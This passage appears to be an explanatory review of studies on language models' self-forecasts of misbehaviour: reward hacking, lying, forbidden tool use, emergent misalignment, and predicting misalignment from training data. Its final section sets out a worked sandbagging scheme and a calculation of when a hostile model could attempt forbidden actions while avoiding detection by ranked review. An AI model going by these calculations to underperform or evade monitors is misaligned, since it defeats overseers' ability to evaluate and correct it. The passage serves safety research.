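Across these six, the models' predictions were 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves, so they weren't simply giving lower numbers whenever the question was about them.

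Asking about AI agents in general gives a smaller average bias partly because the errors cancel out. The answers overstated reward hacking by 31 points and understated the use of forbidden tools by 35, and their average absolute error was no smaller than that of self-reports. When nobody can measure the behaviour directly, Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about AI agents in general and showing the exact items. Answers to that version had an average bias of only −2 points, but they overstated lying by 28 points and understated the use of forbidden tools by 19.

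The self-reports would fail under either review rule. Every model denied in every condition that it would use a forbidden tool, so a team couldn't use the self-reports to rank the conditions by risk. A company that skipped testing whenever a model predicted a rate below 5% would also skip it for models that used forbidden tools often.

The averages leave out nine combinations of model and evaluation in which the model never misbehaved. Correlation is undefined for these combinations, but a prediction of 0% would have been correct. If the models predicted 0% in all nine, including them would reduce the average understatement from 19 points to about 17.

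The wording of the question explains part of the bias. When asked what they "would" do, the models often answered with a policy, such as "I would not", instead of estimating a frequency. In a test on the six smaller models, 72% of their answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% of those about AI agents in general.

Changing the wording didn't reliably produce better forecasts. Slang plus a sentence that made the behaviour sound normal raised one model's correlation to 0.47 on forbidden tools, but didn't work on the others. More explicit descriptions often made the models' denials stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted an average reward-hacking rate of 75% from a vague description and 0% from one that explained that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer for points.

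### Larger models and fine-tuning

Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro weren't clearly better than the smaller models at describing themselves. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation for self-reports was only 0.02 higher for the larger models, though the interval, from −0.12 to 0.17, is wide enough to include a useful improvement. When the models saw the exact items, the correlation was 0.36 for the larger models and 0.32 for the smaller ones, and the larger models' predictions fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own.

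Reasoning improved the predictions that two of the three larger models made from the exact items. It also improved their predictions about AI agents in general, so it seems to have helped them work through the items without adding to their self-knowledge.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict how much more often they would endorse a behaviour when "yes" was the endorsing answer than when "no" was, but the training also changed that tendency. For Qwen2.5-72B, the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour rose from 0.76 to 0.85 after training, but its new predictions correlated more strongly, at 0.95, with its behaviour before training. Further rounds of measurement and training might close this gap, but the researchers ran only one.

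The gains were also narrow. In a separate run, the researchers used the training method from *Looking Inward*, in which a model predicts a property of its next response, such as its second word. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on these predictions rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour across situations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. The researchers' suggested explanation, which they didn't test, is that a model computes its response to a prompt while reading it, so training can teach it to report the result. It would have to memorise a rate across many situations, because it doesn't compute that rate at any one moment.

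### Detecting a large change in a model

Self-reports did better in an experiment that compared different versions of a model. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code. Training on narrow flaws like these can make a model harmful in unrelated ways, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect.

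The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first round of training and less harmful after the second. Across 15 versions, the rank correlation between self-ratings and measured harmfulness was 0.79. Asking a model about itself could therefore be an easy way to detect a large change during training.

This result is compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's because the two studies make different comparisons. Much of the 0.79 comes from distinguishing normal models from ones that researchers deliberately corrupted, just as pooling easy and hard benchmarks raises AUROC. The figure isn't evidence that a model can predict in which situations it would cause harm.

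An alarm based on self-ratings may also stop too early. After the second round of training, the trivia models' average self-rating fell from 0.62 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The two scales aren't directly comparable, because the harmfulness score uses the worst of ten responses to each prompt. Even so, Vaugrante and colleagues found that the smaller models' self-ratings recovered more fully than their behaviour.

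### Predicting misalignment before training

A harder test is to have a model forecast how training will change it. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave forecasters a description of a model, a sample of training data and a type of misbehaviour, such as deception. The forecasters estimated the probability that training on the data would increase that misbehaviour. An increase counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than the changes that harmless training data caused in the same model.

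The test set had 426 cases, and misbehaviour increased in 95 of them (22%). The five models in these cases also forecast their own changes.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.45 |
| Outside frontier models | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open model trained on past cases | 0.68 |
| Outside frontier models shown how weaker models changed | 0.72–0.76 |
| A statistical model using four signals | 0.80 |

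The self-forecasts were slightly worse than guessing, but the difference could be due to chance. With this many cases, the AUROC of uninformative forecasts would have a standard deviation of about 0.03, or more if related cases tend to have the same outcome. The outside forecasters also had an advantage, because they were frontier models and the models forecasting themselves were weaker. Chen and colleagues therefore caution that the low score may reflect poor forecasting in general rather than a specific lack of self-knowledge. To separate these explanations, each of the five models could also forecast the changes in the other four.

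The best method used four signals: how often the type of misbehaviour had increased in past cases, how strongly the data encouraged it, how strongly the data encouraged misbehaviour of any kind, and how often the model already misbehaved in this way. Only the last was specific to the model, and removing it lowered AUROC by just 0.015. Most of the information came from past results and from reading the data, which an outsider can do as well as the model.

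This study also has a clear case of one failure without the other. Given the same four signals, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases nearly as well as the statistical model did, with an AUROC of 0.785. But its Brier score was worse, at 0.206 against 0.134. Always forecasting 22% would have scored 0.173, so the skill scores are −0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol and +0.23 for the statistical model. A team could use either forecaster to pick the riskiest datasets for inspection, but it would need to recalibrate GPT-5.6 Sol before using it to reject every dataset above a fixed probability.

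### The risk in better self-forecasts

Better self-forecasts would help people supervise a model, but they would also help a model working against its supervisors. Barkan and colleagues point out that such a model could choose to act only when it expected to succeed. They discuss cyberattacks and attempts to undermine oversight or acquire resources.

Barkan and colleagues also discuss sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its true ability on a test. Suppose a model's target score is 45%, and it predicts that it will correctly answer 90% of the questions it attempts, when its true rate is 60%. It attempts half the questions, fails the rest on purpose, and scores 30%. The researchers expect current models would miss their targets by enough for evaluators to notice, but warn that calibration could improve quickly.

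Low resolution and confident error limit a hostile model in different ways. Suppose Models B and C each have 100 opportunities to do something forbidden, their forecasts and success rates match those on their ordinary tasks, and their supervisors notice every failed attempt. If a failed attempt is three times as bad for a model as a success is good, the model should act only when its chance of success is above 75%.

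With their current forecasts, both models try everything, and each succeeds an average of 1.5 times before its first failure. If C learned its true success rate of 60%, it would never try. If B learned its true rates, it would try only the 50 opportunities with an 84% chance of success, and would succeed an average of 5.25 times before its first failure. A model with perfect foresight would succeed 60 times and never get caught. Higher resolution is more worrying than the correction of confident error, because the correction helps a model avoid detection only if the model has resolution. Without resolution, the correction makes it more cautious.

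Supervisors can get some of the benefits without improving the model's self-knowledge. They can recalibrate its forecasts using past results, or rank its work with a probe. This is enough for a review queue, but not for an agent that has to decide on its own when to stop, search or ask for help, because the agent doesn't see the corrected numbers.

Keeping the numbers private also gives limited protection if the model sees its own results, because some models in the contract experiment learned from their results to accept fewer contracts. Barkan and colleagues suggest testing how well models forecast their success at evading monitors, for instance when they write code with harmful behaviour that is hard to detect. A high AUROC on those tasks would be concerning even if the model's forecasts were useful in ordinary work.

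For now, the gains from improving a model's forecasts seem larger than the risks on ordinary tasks, where overconfidence already causes damaging mistakes and the correction can stay outside the model. The case for training models to forecast their own success better is weaker in settings where a hostile model could do serious harm.

A hostile model could also use high forecasts to hide results from reviewers who work through a ranked queue. Random checks reduce this risk. If the team reviewing Model B's work spent 40 of its 50 checks on the lowest forecasts and chose the other 10 at random from the remaining results, it would find about 28 failures instead of 32. But any result could come up for review, and over time the team would learn how often B's high forecasts were wrong.
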